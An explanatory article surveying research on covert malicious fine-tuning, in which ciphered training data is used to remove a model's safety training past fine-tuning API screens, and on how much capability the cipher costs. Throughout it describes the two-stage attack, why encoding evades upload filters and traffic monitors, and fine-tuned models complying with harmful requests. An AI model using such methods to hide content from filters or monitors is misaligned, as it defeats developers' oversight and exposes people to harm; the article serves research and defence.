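# The capability cost of fine-tuning a model in cipher to remove its safety training

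## Fine-tuning in cipher and how its cost is measured

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an already trained language model to a narrower job. A company that keeps its model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves) private can still sell fine-tuning through a fine-tuning API, a service that lets customers upload examples and use a model trained further on them. In 2024, researchers showed on GPT-4 that a customer could use such a service to remove a model's safety training by teaching it harmful behaviour in cipher. The resulting model answers harmful requests in the cipher it has just learned, but it is less capable in that cipher than in plain English. Researchers have since tried to measure this loss of capability, because a large enough loss would make the attack hardly worth carrying out.

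Most customers fine-tune models for more ordinary purposes. OpenAI's August 2023 launch notice, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, gives as examples a brand's tone of voice, reliable output formats and a model that always replies in German. The customer supplies prompts paired with the replies they want, and OpenAI uses the pairs to update the weights, as its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide explains. Because OpenAI hosts the fine-tuned model, it can inspect the examples before training, test the finished model and monitor every exchange afterwards, which nobody can do once a model's weights are public.

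OpenAI is now closing its self-serve version of the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

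### Safety training and the screens around it

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers add it after the model has already learned subjects such as chemistry and programming from a vast body of text, so an attacker who wants to remove the refusals only has to make the model willing to answer. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which as few as ten harmful examples were enough to do this.

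Companies that sell fine-tuning therefore screen the data customers upload. According to its 2023 notice, OpenAI filters training data with its standard moderation system and a second one built on GPT-4. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, checks the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and fails the job if it finds any above a set severity. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* also describes a test after training, in which an automated system holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks it if too many replies are harmful. OpenAI runs a similar test across 13 categories. The upload screens can be oversensitive. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer trying to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini quotes a rejection for an "unsafe training file" and insists that the file contained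 nothing unsafe.

Screens like these block an attacker who uploads harmful examples in plain English. When Halawi and colleagues submitted their examples unencoded, OpenAI's filter flagged 99% of the data and rejected the job. Attackers use a cipher because a filter cannot detect harmful content in text it cannot read.

The attack, which Halawi and colleagues named covert malicious fine-tuning, has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains the model on harmless examples until it can read and write an encoding it did not know. In the second, the attacker trains it to answer harmful requests in that encoding. No single example looks harmful at either stage.

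### Codes and tokens

The attackers in these experiments use two kinds of encoding. A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another fixed letter or symbol. For instance, moving every letter one place along the alphabet turns "the cat sat" into "uif dbu tbu". A steganographic encoding hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. For example, the first letters of the sentences in the note "Tom called. Eggs are on the counter. Ann is late." spell "tea".

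Substitution produces gibberish, so an inspector can see that something is odd, whereas the note about Tom looks ordinary. But a model using the note's code has to write a lot of filler, because ten words carry only three letters.

The one-place shift is old and common, so a model may well have learned it from the web. But Halawi and colleagues point out that there are 26 factorial ways to shuffle the alphabet, about 4 × 10²⁶, so any particular random shuffle is almost certainly absent from the model's pretraining data and the attacker has to teach it.

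Learning a cipher is hard for a language model partly because the model does not read individual letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and the model reads and writes sequences of those tokens. A common word such as "cat" is usually one token. Its enciphered form, "dbu", will probably be split into smaller pieces because the vocabulary wasn't designed for enciphered text, so the model has to process several fragments instead of one word. Halawi and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to learning a cipher, along with having to use the cipher directly, without translating through English.

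Some ciphers are too hard for the model to learn. For *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) built a collection of cipher attacks for testing defences. They at first included two stronger ciphers whose output depends on more than a fixed table of letters, but dropped both because the fine-tuned model could not produce harmful answers in either one. This was sensible for testing defences, but it means that an average cost measured on such a collection covers only ciphers the model managed to learn and leaves out those in which it lost its ability entirely.

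### How much of the exchange stays in code

The experiments also differ in which part of the exchange must stay in code, called the encoded channel. This difference matters at least as much as the choice of cipher, but is easy to overlook when comparing the main reported figures.

Suppose only the question is in code. The model can then translate it into English, think in English and reply in English, and the code is a hurdle it clears once. Much of the evidence on recent Claude models comes from tests close to this. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, encoded benchmark questions but sent the answer choices in plain text. They did no fine-tuning either; the code arrived in the prompt. (Some of their 19 cipher-based attacks also ask the model to disguise its reply, so the category is a little untidy.)

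Covert malicious fine-tuning requires both the request and the answer to be in cipher, because a filter on the finished model's traffic could read either one if it were in English. Halawi and colleagues tested their model with the questions, answer choices and replies all in cipher.

The widest channel also includes the model's reasoning. Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, write even more. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent given an encoded instruction would decode it once and then do the rest of the work in plain text, where a monitor would catch it. To stay hidden, an attacker has to keep the agent working in cipher throughout. This seems much harder than translation, because Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), whose work Zhu and colleagues summarise, found that models struggle to reason in a cipher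 even when they can translate it accurately. A small capability loss on encoded questions is therefore weak evidence that the loss would stay small if the attacker also had to hide the reasoning.

### Answering and answering well

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For years it was the main figure in papers on jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. The rate doesn't measure whether the answers would help anyone, so a model that replies to every harmful request with fluent nonsense scores 100%. Fine-tuning in cipher could likewise leave a model with high compliance but answers of little use.

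Halawi and colleagues measured compliance and accuracy separately. They counted how often their model complied with 520 harmful instructions and tested its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 harmless multiple-choice questions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, also distinguish an attack's success rate from its utility.

Nikolić and colleagues give two reasons why grading the harmful answers themselves works badly. Judging whether dangerous instructions are any good takes expertise that few human graders have and that an AI grader may also lack. And even a competent grader who finds a bad answer cannot tell whether the attack damaged the model or the model lacked the knowledge to begin with. Telling these apart requires a score for the same model without its refusals.

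Youstra and colleagues graded their model's harmful answers by decoding them and running them through StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores how useful a reply is as well as whether the model refused. This is better than counting refusals, but Nikolić and colleagues would object that it still relies on a language model to assess the content.

Harmless questions with known answers avoid both difficulties. Anyone can check the answer to a sum, and the model will answer the same sum in plain text, which provides a comparison. This method assumes that the capability loss on harmless questions carries over to harmful requests, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption seems safe enough for reading, since a cipher scrambles a question about an enzyme in the same way whatever the enzyme is for. It seems less safe for writing, because a multiple-choice test requires one letter at the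 end, while a harmful request usually requires pages of encoded instructions, where a single garbled quantity could ruin the result. Multiple-choice scores therefore probably understate the damage to long encoded answers.

### Points, percentages and guesses

Capability cost is the accuracy or answer quality a model loses when it works in an encoded channel instead of plain text. Say a model gets 80% of a set of four-option questions right in plain text and 60% in code. It has lost 20 percentage points. Relative degradation expresses the same loss as a share of what the model started with:

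relative degradation = 1 − (encoded accuracy ÷ plain-text accuracy) = 1 − (60 ÷ 80) = 25%

Zhu and colleagues report this figure for their jailbreaks. Researchers call the capability a model loses from any jailbreak, encoded or not, the jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues define it in the same form, as baseline accuracy minus jailbroken accuracy, divided by baseline accuracy.

The two teams, however, calculate accuracy slightly differently. Nikolić and colleagues exclude questions that the model refused, while Zhu and colleagues include them. If a jailbroken model refuses 20 out of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right, its accuracy is 75% by the first method and 60% by the second. Relative to a plain-text score of 80%, the loss is about 6% by the first method and 25% by the second.

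The choice of baseline can also change the measured capability loss. Comparing a fine-tuned model's score in cipher with the original model's score in English combines any general harm from fine-tuning with the difficulty of working in cipher. Separating the two requires also testing the fine-tuned model in plain English.

Then there is guessing. Someone who picks at random on four-option questions gets 25% of them right, so the model in the example had only 55 points of real ability to lose, and in code it keeps 35 of them. The loss is 20 out of 55, or about 36%:

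loss corrected for guessing = (plain-text accuracy − encoded accuracy) ÷ (plain-text accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Nikolić and colleagues include this correction in their formulas. A few invented scores on four-option questions show how much it can matter.

| Plain-text accuracy | Encoded accuracy | Points lost | Relative degradation | Loss corrected for guessing |
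|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 20 | 25% | 36% |
| 40% | 30% | 10 | 25% | 67% |
| 90% | 80% | 10 | 11% | 15% |
| 80% | 25% | 55 | 69% | 100% |

The models in the top two rows have the same relative degradation, but the weaker one has lost two thirds of its score above chance. Relative degradation can be especially misleading when comparing small and large models, because small models start closer to chance. In the third row, the loss looks mild on every measure, but wrong answers have doubled from 10 in 100 to 20, which someone relying on the answers would notice.

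The model in the bottom row understands nothing in cipher and guesses every answer, yet its relative degradation is only 69%. On arithmetic problems with open answers, where guessing earns almost nothing, the same failure would give a relative degradation of nearly 100%. Figures from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable unless they are corrected for guessing.

The correction assumes that a model guesses when it can't answer a question. Some models instead refuse, or reply in cipher so garbled that the grader finds no answer, and they can score well below 25%. A fall from 80% to 10% gives a corrected loss of 127%, which makes no sense as a share of ability. In such cases, the two raw accuracies are the better guide.

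## GPT-4 in 2024: the first measurement

Halawi and colleagues at UC Berkeley and MIT devised the attack and were the first to measure how much it reduced the model's capabilities. They presented their results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. OpenAI had given them early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning to look for weaknesses. Only trusted commercial partners could fine-tune GPT-4 at the time, so an ordinary customer couldn't have done the same.

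The attack counted as a success only if the fine-tuned model was both unsafe and capable, and by the reported figures it was. The model complied with 99.4% of harmful requests in cipher and still correctly answered about three quarters of the questions on a school science test. But the test is fairly easy and needs only short replies.

### A school science test in cipher

The test was ARC-Challenge, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues compiled from real exams for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13 and introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018). One question is which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it, and the options are luster, mass, weight and hardness. The set is called "Challenge" because it includes only questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched a large body of web text for a matching sentence, and the other chose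 answers based on which words tend to occur together. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

Halawi and colleagues gave their model the 1,172 test-set questions in a substitution cipher. Each prompt began with five worked examples. The answer choices and the model's replies were also in cipher, so the model could not write out an English translation before answering. The researchers ran the test once after the model had learned the cipher and again after they had trained it to answer harmful requests.

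The table gives the models' scores and the two measures of loss calculated from them. Each loss is relative to the same model's score in plain English, which was 96.4% for GPT-4 and 85.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model.

| Model and condition | Accuracy in code | Points lost | Relative degradation | Loss corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, after learning the cipher | 80.5% | 15.9 | 16% | 22% |
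| GPT-4, after the harmful stage as well | 75.3% | 21.1 | 22% | 30% |
| GPT-4, with a tenth of the cipher training | 67.2% | 29.2 | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-4, with the cipher taught another way | 84.0% | 12.4 | 13% | 17% |
| GPT-4, steganographic encoding | 84.3% | 12.1 | 13% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, after learning the cipher | 26.0% | 59.2 | 69% | 98% |

An attacker would end up with the model in the second row, which had lost 30% of its ability above chance. GPT-4 got about 42 of the 1,172 questions wrong in English. The finished attack model, working in cipher, got about 290 wrong, nearly seven times as many.

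The harmful stage accounts for 5.2 of the 21.1 points lost. Halawi and colleagues call this a slight fall and suggest that the harmful examples made the model more specialised because they cover a narrow range of content. That's plausible, but any second round of training might have had the same effect. They don't report running the second stage with harmless examples, which would have tested this.

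Some of these gaps could be due to chance, which can move a score on 1,172 questions by about 2.5 points in either direction. The 5.2-point fall is probably real, but the 3.5-point gap between the two ways of teaching the cipher is borderline. Each condition has only one score, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

### More training, a different code, a weaker model

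With a tenth of the cipher training, GPT-4 scored 67.2% instead of 80.5%, losing 41% of its above-chance ability instead of 22%. The capability loss for a given cipher therefore depends on how much the model has practiced it. An attacker with more patience or money could presumably reduce the loss further, but two measurements aren't enough to show how much further, or where the curve flattens out.

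The 67.2% and 80.5% scores both come from models that had learned the cipher but had not yet had the harmful training. Models at that stage still refuse most harmful requests. If the harmful training lowered the less practised model's score by another five points, the result would be about 62%.

The steganographic encoding reduced capability less than the main cipher did, with a score of 84.3%. Halawi and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 reasoning better in the language it was trained on. Tokenization may also contribute, because their code hides whole words inside ordinary English, so the model still sees each word in its usual form and doesn't have to assemble it from letters. They don't make clear whether they measured this score before or after the harmful stage. If it was before, the steganographic code beat the cipher by about four points, and if it was after, by nine.

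Accuracy also doesn't measure how much longer the steganographic code makes a message. In one of the paper's examples, a harmless seven-word question about the way to the park becomes 28 words when hidden. At that rate, a page of instructions would fill about four pages, and the model would have to keep the hidden message coherent while producing the filler. A test that needs only a few words in reply barely measures whether the model can do this.

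GPT-3.5 Turbo got the same cipher training but learned almost nothing from it. It scored 26.0% in cipher, which is indistinguishable from guessing. It scored 85.2% on the same questions in English, so it had the knowledge but could not use it in cipher. The relative degradation of 69% understates the failure, since the loss is 98% after correcting for guessing.

Halawi and colleagues conclude from this contrast that such attacks will become more powerful as models grow. The direction seems right to me based on two data points, but two models from the same company can differ in much besides size. Researchers did not test the idea on a range of sizes until the following year, with Llama models.

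### Where the plain-text scores come from

The capability cost depends on both the plain-text score and the cipher score, and the plain-text scores here probably come from other people's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 96.3% for GPT-4 and 85.2% for GPT-3.5 on ARC-Challenge, with 25 worked examples in the prompt instead of five. The difference probably matters little for GPT-4, since a model that gets 96% of the questions right with 25 examples should do about as well with five.

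A more important limitation is that the fine-tuned model has no plain-English score, so it is unclear how much of the 21-point loss comes from the cipher and how much from the fine-tuning. An attacker who has to use the cipher incurs both losses, but separating them would help predict the loss from a gentler training method or an easier cipher.

Halawi and colleagues also compared their model with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can remove the refusals from such a model at home without a cipher, so attacking GPT-4 is worth the effort only if GPT-4 in cipher is still the better model. They report a score of 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and conclude that GPT-4 in cipher can "substantially outperform open-source LLMs".

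This comparison is unsound because the 57.4% almost certainly comes from a harder version of the test. It matches the figure that Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) published for their own model in *Llama 2*. Testers can show a model all the options and ask it to choose, or hide the options and measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Hiding them makes some questions close to unanswerable. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example of a question that asks which item has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is right if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if one of them is an elephant. Borchmann tested Llama 2 70B both ways and got 57.4% with the options hidden and 79.6% with them shown.

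GPT-4 saw all the options in both English and cipher, so on equal terms Llama 2 70B beats the finished attack model by about four points. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports an even higher score for Llama 2 70B, 85.1% with 25 worked examples, which is above every score GPT-4 achieved in cipher. Llama 2 was already out of date when the attack became public. A month earlier, *Yuan 2.0-M32* (2024), a paper on another language model, had listed Meta's newer Llama 3 70B at 93.3%.

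School science questions may be too easy to separate these models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in English and Llama 2 70B scored 69.9%, so GPT-4 could lose more ability and still stay ahead. But if GPT-4 lost the same 30% of its above-chance score on MMLU from the cipher and the harmful training, it would score about 68%, just below Llama 2. This is a rough estimate, and the loss on harder questions could well be larger.

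### What 99.4% compliance measures

The compliance rate looks much more alarming than the accuracy figures. GPT-4 complied with 3 of 520 harmful instructions in plain English before fine-tuning, and with 517 of the 520 in cipher afterward.

To get this number, Halawi and colleagues decoded each reply and had GPT-4 grade it. The grader first decided whether the reply was a refusal. Any other reply counted as compliance if it was both harmful and on topic. The grading did not assess whether the reply was correct, complete or specific enough to act on.

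In the paper's sample transcripts, which Halawi and colleagues picked at random, even vague replies counted as compliance. When asked for a website that promotes racism, GPT-4 wrote that the website now existed and described its contents in general terms, but produced neither a website nor code for one. When asked for a program that can break into a secure network, it wrote a general paragraph of the kind found in any introduction to computer security. The cipher may not have caused the vagueness, since GPT-4 might have answered just as vaguely in English if it had not refused.

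Compliance can rise while accuracy falls. After the cipher stage alone, the model complied with 25.8% of the harmful instructions and scored 80.5% on the science questions. The harmful stage raised compliance to 99.4% and lowered accuracy to 75.3%. The steganographic version complied slightly less often than the cipher version, at 95.1%, and was more accurate.

After learning the cipher from only harmless examples, GPT-4 complied with 25.8% of harmful requests written in it and refused the rest. So at least some of its safety training carried over into the cipher along with its knowledge of science. The attacker needed the second stage, which reduced accuracy further, to remove that safety training.

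### Multiple choice and written answers

An attacker mostly wants prose from the model, and one small experiment in the paper bears on the quality of that prose. Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 the cipher in two ways. The second scored higher on ARC-Challenge, 84.0% against 80.5%, but they used the first for their main experiments because they thought its written answers were better.

To check this impression, Halawi and colleagues gave both models 100 harmless prompts that neither had seen in training. GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair for accuracy and style, without being told which model had written which. It preferred the model with the lower ARC-Challenge score 58.2% of the time. They suggest that the results differ because ARC-Challenge measures comprehension and recall, while the comparison measures the quality of longer writing.

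Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If the two models wrote equally well, a split of 58 to 42 or wider would occur about 13% of the time. The odd 0.2% probably means that they left out ties, in which case there were fewer than 100 comparisons and the evidence is even weaker. The grader also gave a single verdict on accuracy and style together, so the preferred model may have been more fluent but no more accurate. The experiment gives a reason not to treat a multiple-choice score as a measure of writing quality, but it is only weak evidence that the two diverged.

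It also can't be used to measure how much the cipher damages writing, because both models were writing in cipher. That would require comparing the decoded answers with answers to the same prompts in plain English. Halawi and colleagues report no such comparison, and they quantify the cipher's damage only for multiple-choice accuracy.

### How much of GPT-4's ability carried over

Halawi and colleagues describe GPT-4's abilities as "largely transferring to ciphertext queries", which is fair for factual knowledge. The model answered three quarters of the school science questions correctly in cipher. It must have drawn mostly on what it had learned in ordinary text, since training in the cipher could hardly have taught it much science. Even after the harmful stage, it kept about 70% of its score above chance.

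It is much less clear whether the same is true of reasoning, because ARC-Challenge requires so little of it. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) had people label 192 of the Challenge questions by what a student would need to answer them. Basic facts were the most important kind of knowledge for 78 questions. Only 19 questions mainly required combining two or more pieces of evidence, and only 8 mainly required calculation. The reasoning labels are not very reliable, since all the annotators agreed on the main type for just 27 questions, but many of them would have to be wrong for ARC-Challenge to be a test of long reasoning.

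Multiple choice also helps a model that reads the cipher imperfectly. If it can read most of a question and three of the four options, it can often eliminate enough options to find the right answer. Clark and colleagues' filter works against the crudest version of this, because it removed questions that a program could answer by word association ("mineral", for instance, is associated with "hardness" far more than with "luster"). But GPT-4 can do much better than word association on a partly legible question.

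Errors have more chances to build up in longer work. Suppose, for illustration, that working in cipher adds a 2% chance of a mistake at each step and that the model never catches its mistakes. On one-step questions, the model would lose 2% of the answers it would otherwise get right. On 30-step problems it would lose about 45%, because 0.98^30 is about 0.55. Real models sometimes notice their errors, and some steps matter more than others, so the true figure could be quite different. But a test made up almost entirely of one-step and two-step questions could not show whether a cipher ruins long reasoning or leaves it nearly intact.

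These questions were also easy for GPT-4, which answered 96.4% of them correctly in English, so on most of them it presumably had some capacity to spare for dealing with the cipher. It would have less to spare on problems that are already hard for it in English, and the loss would probably be greater. The requests that would make the attack worthwhile are more likely to be hard ones, since an attacker doesn't need to remove GPT-4's safety training to get answers to simple factual questions.

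## Llama 3.1 in 2025: model size and the difficulty of the cipher

Halawi and colleagues compared only two models, and one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, learned almost nothing from the cipher training. In 2025, Youstra and colleagues repeated the school science test in cipher with four models, including two sizes of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with public weights. The smaller Llama failed completely, while the larger one got most of the questions right.

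### Four models in one cipher

The table gives the accuracies from the paper's chart and the losses calculated from those accuracies. The "8B" and "70B" in the Llama names stand for 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

| Model | Plain-text accuracy | Accuracy in cipher | Points lost | Relative degradation | Loss corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4% | 24% | 59.4 | 71% | 102% |
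| GPT-4o mini | 90.4% | 45% | 45.4 | 50% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.8% | 61% | 33.8 | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 96.3% | 70% | 26.3 | 27% | 37% |

Llama 3.1 8B scored no better than chance on ARC-Challenge in cipher. Youstra and colleagues attribute this to poor reasoning in cipher. But ARC-Challenge requires so little reasoning that a model with even a rough grasp of the text should beat chance, so it seems more likely that the model either couldn't read the questions or couldn't write legible answers.

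The loss shrinks from each row to the next on all three measures. Youstra and colleagues call this a scaling law between a model's size and the effectiveness of the attack, though four data points are little evidence for one. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4o mini or GPT-4, so only the two Llama models, which belong to the same family, allow a clean comparison by size. The larger has nearly nine times as many weights, and it kept about half of its above-chance ability, while the smaller kept none.

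The gap between English and cipher accuracy narrows partly because of the test. The weakest model scored 83.4% in English, so accuracy could rise by less than 17 points in English but by 76 points in cipher. On harder questions, a larger model would also gain a lot in English, and the gap might not narrow at all. Youstra and colleagues leave open whether the trend holds for harder tasks and stronger models.

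Youstra and colleagues' GPT-4 score of 70% is also lower than the original result. Halawi and colleagues got 80.5% after the cipher training and 75.3% after the harmful stage, and Youstra and colleagues don't specify which stage their figure comes from. The amount of cipher training could explain the difference, because Halawi and colleagues' GPT-4 scored 67.2% when it was given a tenth of that training. Two teams attacking the same model with the same kind of cipher got results at least five points apart, so small differences between studies of this attack don't mean much.

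### Ciphers too hard to learn

Youstra and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for the rest of their work. This model could not produce harmful answers in the two stronger ciphers they dropped, which were an autokey cipher and a toy version of the widely used RSA encryption system.

In an autokey cipher, the replacement for each letter depends on earlier letters of the message, so the model has to keep track of them as it writes. RSA turns text into numbers, raises them to large powers and takes remainders, which is hard to do without using a calculator or writing out the steps.

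Harder ciphers probably reduce a model's capability more. Llama 3.1 70B lost about half of its above-chance ability in a substitution cipher and produced nothing usable in the harder ones. Youstra and colleagues give no accuracy scores for the ciphers they dropped, so their result shows that there is a limit but not how the loss grows as ciphers approach it. They expect future models to learn increasingly sophisticated ciphers, which would raise the limit.

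*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested decryption of harmless texts across a wider range of ciphers. It encrypted 262 short texts, such as an invented passport record, with each of nine ciphers, for a total of 2,358 problems. Each prompt showed a model three texts with their encrypted versions and asked it to decrypt a fourth. The models had no fine-tuning and answered in English. An answer counted only if every character was right.

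Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had the highest average score, 45.1%. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 40.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.4%. Scores varied widely between ciphers. Claude decrypted 83.2% of the texts when the cipher moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, but only 1.9% when a secret keyword set a different shift for each position. This second cipher, the Vigenère, is closely related to the autokey cipher that Llama failed on. The highest score on the Vigenère cipher was o1's 7.3%.

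A cipher that is easy to break can still be hard for a language model. One of the nine ciphers swaps neighbouring letters in pairs, which is easy for a person to undo, yet Claude scored only 6.9% on it. A model that reads text in chunks of several letters may have trouble working out which letters to swap, though Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Llama 3.1 70B could decrypt almost nothing here, yet it answered 61% of science questions in cipher in the study by Youstra and colleagues. One reason is that fine-tuning gives a model far more practice than three examples in a prompt. Another is that only perfect decryptions counted as correct here. The texts average 134 characters, so a model that got each character right 99% of the time, with errors falling at random, would decrypt only about 26% of them perfectly. It could still understand nearly all of them well enough to answer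 a multiple-choice question.

### Words in pieces

None of this explains why a model answers so many fewer questions correctly in a cipher it has learned. Tokenization may be one cause, because the tokenizer splits enciphered words into fragments that are unfamiliar to the model.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting words into fragments lowers a model's performance when there is nothing to decipher. They gave models correctly spelled English questions but split every word into single letters, so that "cat" became three tokens instead of one. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 76.2% to 53.8%, a loss of 44% of its above-chance accuracy.

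In cipher, the same model lost all of its measured capability. Single letters are the finest possible split of English text, and Zheng and colleagues found that finer splits generally do more damage. Splitting text into fragments therefore probably accounts for less than half of this model's loss in cipher. This bound is rough because the two teams got different plain-text scores for Llama 3.1 8B, and only the model in the cipher test had been fine-tuned. Enciphered text might also do extra harm when its fragments happen to look like real syllables.

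Splitting words affected models of almost the same size very differently. On the same questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba, lost 2.6 points, while OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, lost 44.6. After correcting for guessing, the losses were 4% for Qwen, 44% for Llama and 86% for OLMo. Size can't explain that spread, so something about how developers train a model must matter too. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a general rule about size from the Llama and GPT results.

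*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how models can process text split into single letters. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state for every token. The researchers fed three small models single letters and found that the internal states came to resemble the models' own representations of whole words. On ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma 2 9B rebuilt up to 97% of the original tokens, and the other two models rebuilt 55% and 71%.

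They then removed the rebuilt words from the internal states. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this from the early layers onward, but hardly at all when they started in later layers, after the model had already used the words. Stopping the letters of each word from exchanging information in the early layers also reduced word recovery and accuracy. Together, the experiments establish that putting the words back together causally contributes to these models' ability to answer questions about split text. Across model families, though, the number of words a model rebuilds predicts its accuracy poorly. Qwen rebuilt the fewest and lost only 4 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B rebuilt more and lost 33.8.

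A fine-tuned model may well do something similar in cipher, but that is conjecture. It would be harder, because the letters "dbu" don't spell "cat". The model would have to learn a new mapping from the fragments to the word and apply it early enough for later layers to use the result. Larger models have more layers, which could be one reason they lose less capability.

### Learning a code from examples

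*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested a code that does not break words into fragments. It replaced whole tokens with other whole tokens of similar frequency, so that "school" might become "apple" everywhere. The models were not fine-tuned and had to learn the code from worked examples in the prompt.

Models can often guess an answer from the words that remain in English, so the researchers also ran a version with no code to learn. Each occurrence of a replaced token got a new random substitute, so "school" might be "apple" in one place and "river" in the next. The difference between the two scores measures how much a model gained from a consistent code.

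The models gained a little from a consistent code compared with a random one. Llama 3.1 8B classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with 60% of its vocabulary replaced. With 20 examples, it scored 72.3% on the consistent code and 64.7% on the random one. With 50 examples, it scored 82.6% and 72.5%. On a sentence-completion test with 30% of the vocabulary replaced, its score was only about two points higher with the consistent code. Across four models and four tests with 20 examples each, the consistent code gave the higher score in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the largest gain was 9.5 points.

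Accuracy on the consistent code fell smoothly as Fang and colleagues replaced more of the vocabulary. They swapped whole tokens for whole tokens, so the drop can't have come from words being split into fragments. An unfamiliar code therefore lowers accuracy by itself, at least when a model has seen only a few examples. The size of this drop doesn't carry over to fine-tuning in a letter cipher, where the model gets much more practice and has only 26 replacements to learn instead of many thousands.

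Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B on both versions, but surprisingly, the gap between the versions was no larger for the 70B model. The larger model seems to have been better at making sense of damaged text in general, with no clear advantage in learning the code. This could also explain part of the improvement with size that Youstra and colleagues found, since a larger model that reads only some of the words in an enciphered question may be better at working out the rest. Testing this would require comparing how accurately the models translate the cipher with how well they answer questions in it.

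Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced 30 common words and checked which words the model's layers favoured just before each replacement appeared. With more examples, the deeper layers began to favour the substitute over the original word, but only when the code was consistent. The researchers call the trend weak.

### Common and rare codes

A model may also do badly in a code just because it has seen little text written in it. Letter shifts are useful for testing this because how often people use a shift has little to do with how hard it is. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that people on internet forums use the 13-place shift to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, while the one-place and three-place shifts appear in tutorials. A two-place shift takes fewer steps to undo than a 13-place shift,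 but it is much rarer.

McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts, telling it which shift they had used and giving it an example. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on every other one. Rarity clearly had a large effect, because if only difficulty mattered, GPT-4 would have done better with the two-place shift than with the 13-place shift. In a 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, the researchers found that o1 scored much higher in many of their tests but showed the same overall pattern.

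Fine-tuning in cipher partly makes up for a cipher's rarity in the original training data by giving the model more practice. The improvement Halawi and colleagues got from ten times as much cipher training is consistent with this. But a few rounds of fine-tuning can't match the vast amount of English a model has read, so some of the penalty presumably remains. These experiments don't measure how much, because none compared a model fine-tuned on a common cipher with one fine-tuned on an equally difficult rare cipher.

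### Reading in code and writing in code

A model working in a fully encoded channel has to decode the question, find the answer and encode it again. *CipherBank* tests only the decoding, and its scores partly reflect how well a model can discover the cipher's rule. When Li and colleagues told the models which cipher was used, the score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose by 31.8 points, o1-mini's by 14.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 5.3. Fine-tuning teaches the rule in advance, so a fine-tuned model avoids this part of the capability loss.

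The remaining difficulty is applying the rule letter after letter. Li and colleagues compared scores on texts averaging 70 characters with scores on texts averaging 182. On the longer texts, o1's score fell from 47.6% to 34.4% and o1-mini's roughly halved, while Claude's barely changed. If o1 had made errors at random at the rate its score on short texts implies, it would have scored only about 15% on the longer ones. Its errors must therefore cluster, probably because it handles some ciphers well and others hardly at all. Calculations that assume errors at each step are independent can thus overstate how much accuracy falls on long tasks.

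The models also guessed, often writing a synonym of the right word, which suggests that they had decoded part of a sentence and filled in the rest from context. To make guessing harder, Li and colleagues added noise to 40 of the most predictable texts, and Claude's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1%. Scores also dropped when the researchers encrypted digits as well as letters. A model can use context to fill in a missing word in a familiar sentence, but not a passport number or a measurement. Ordinary school science questions provide plenty of context, so a test made of them will tend to hide this kind of error.

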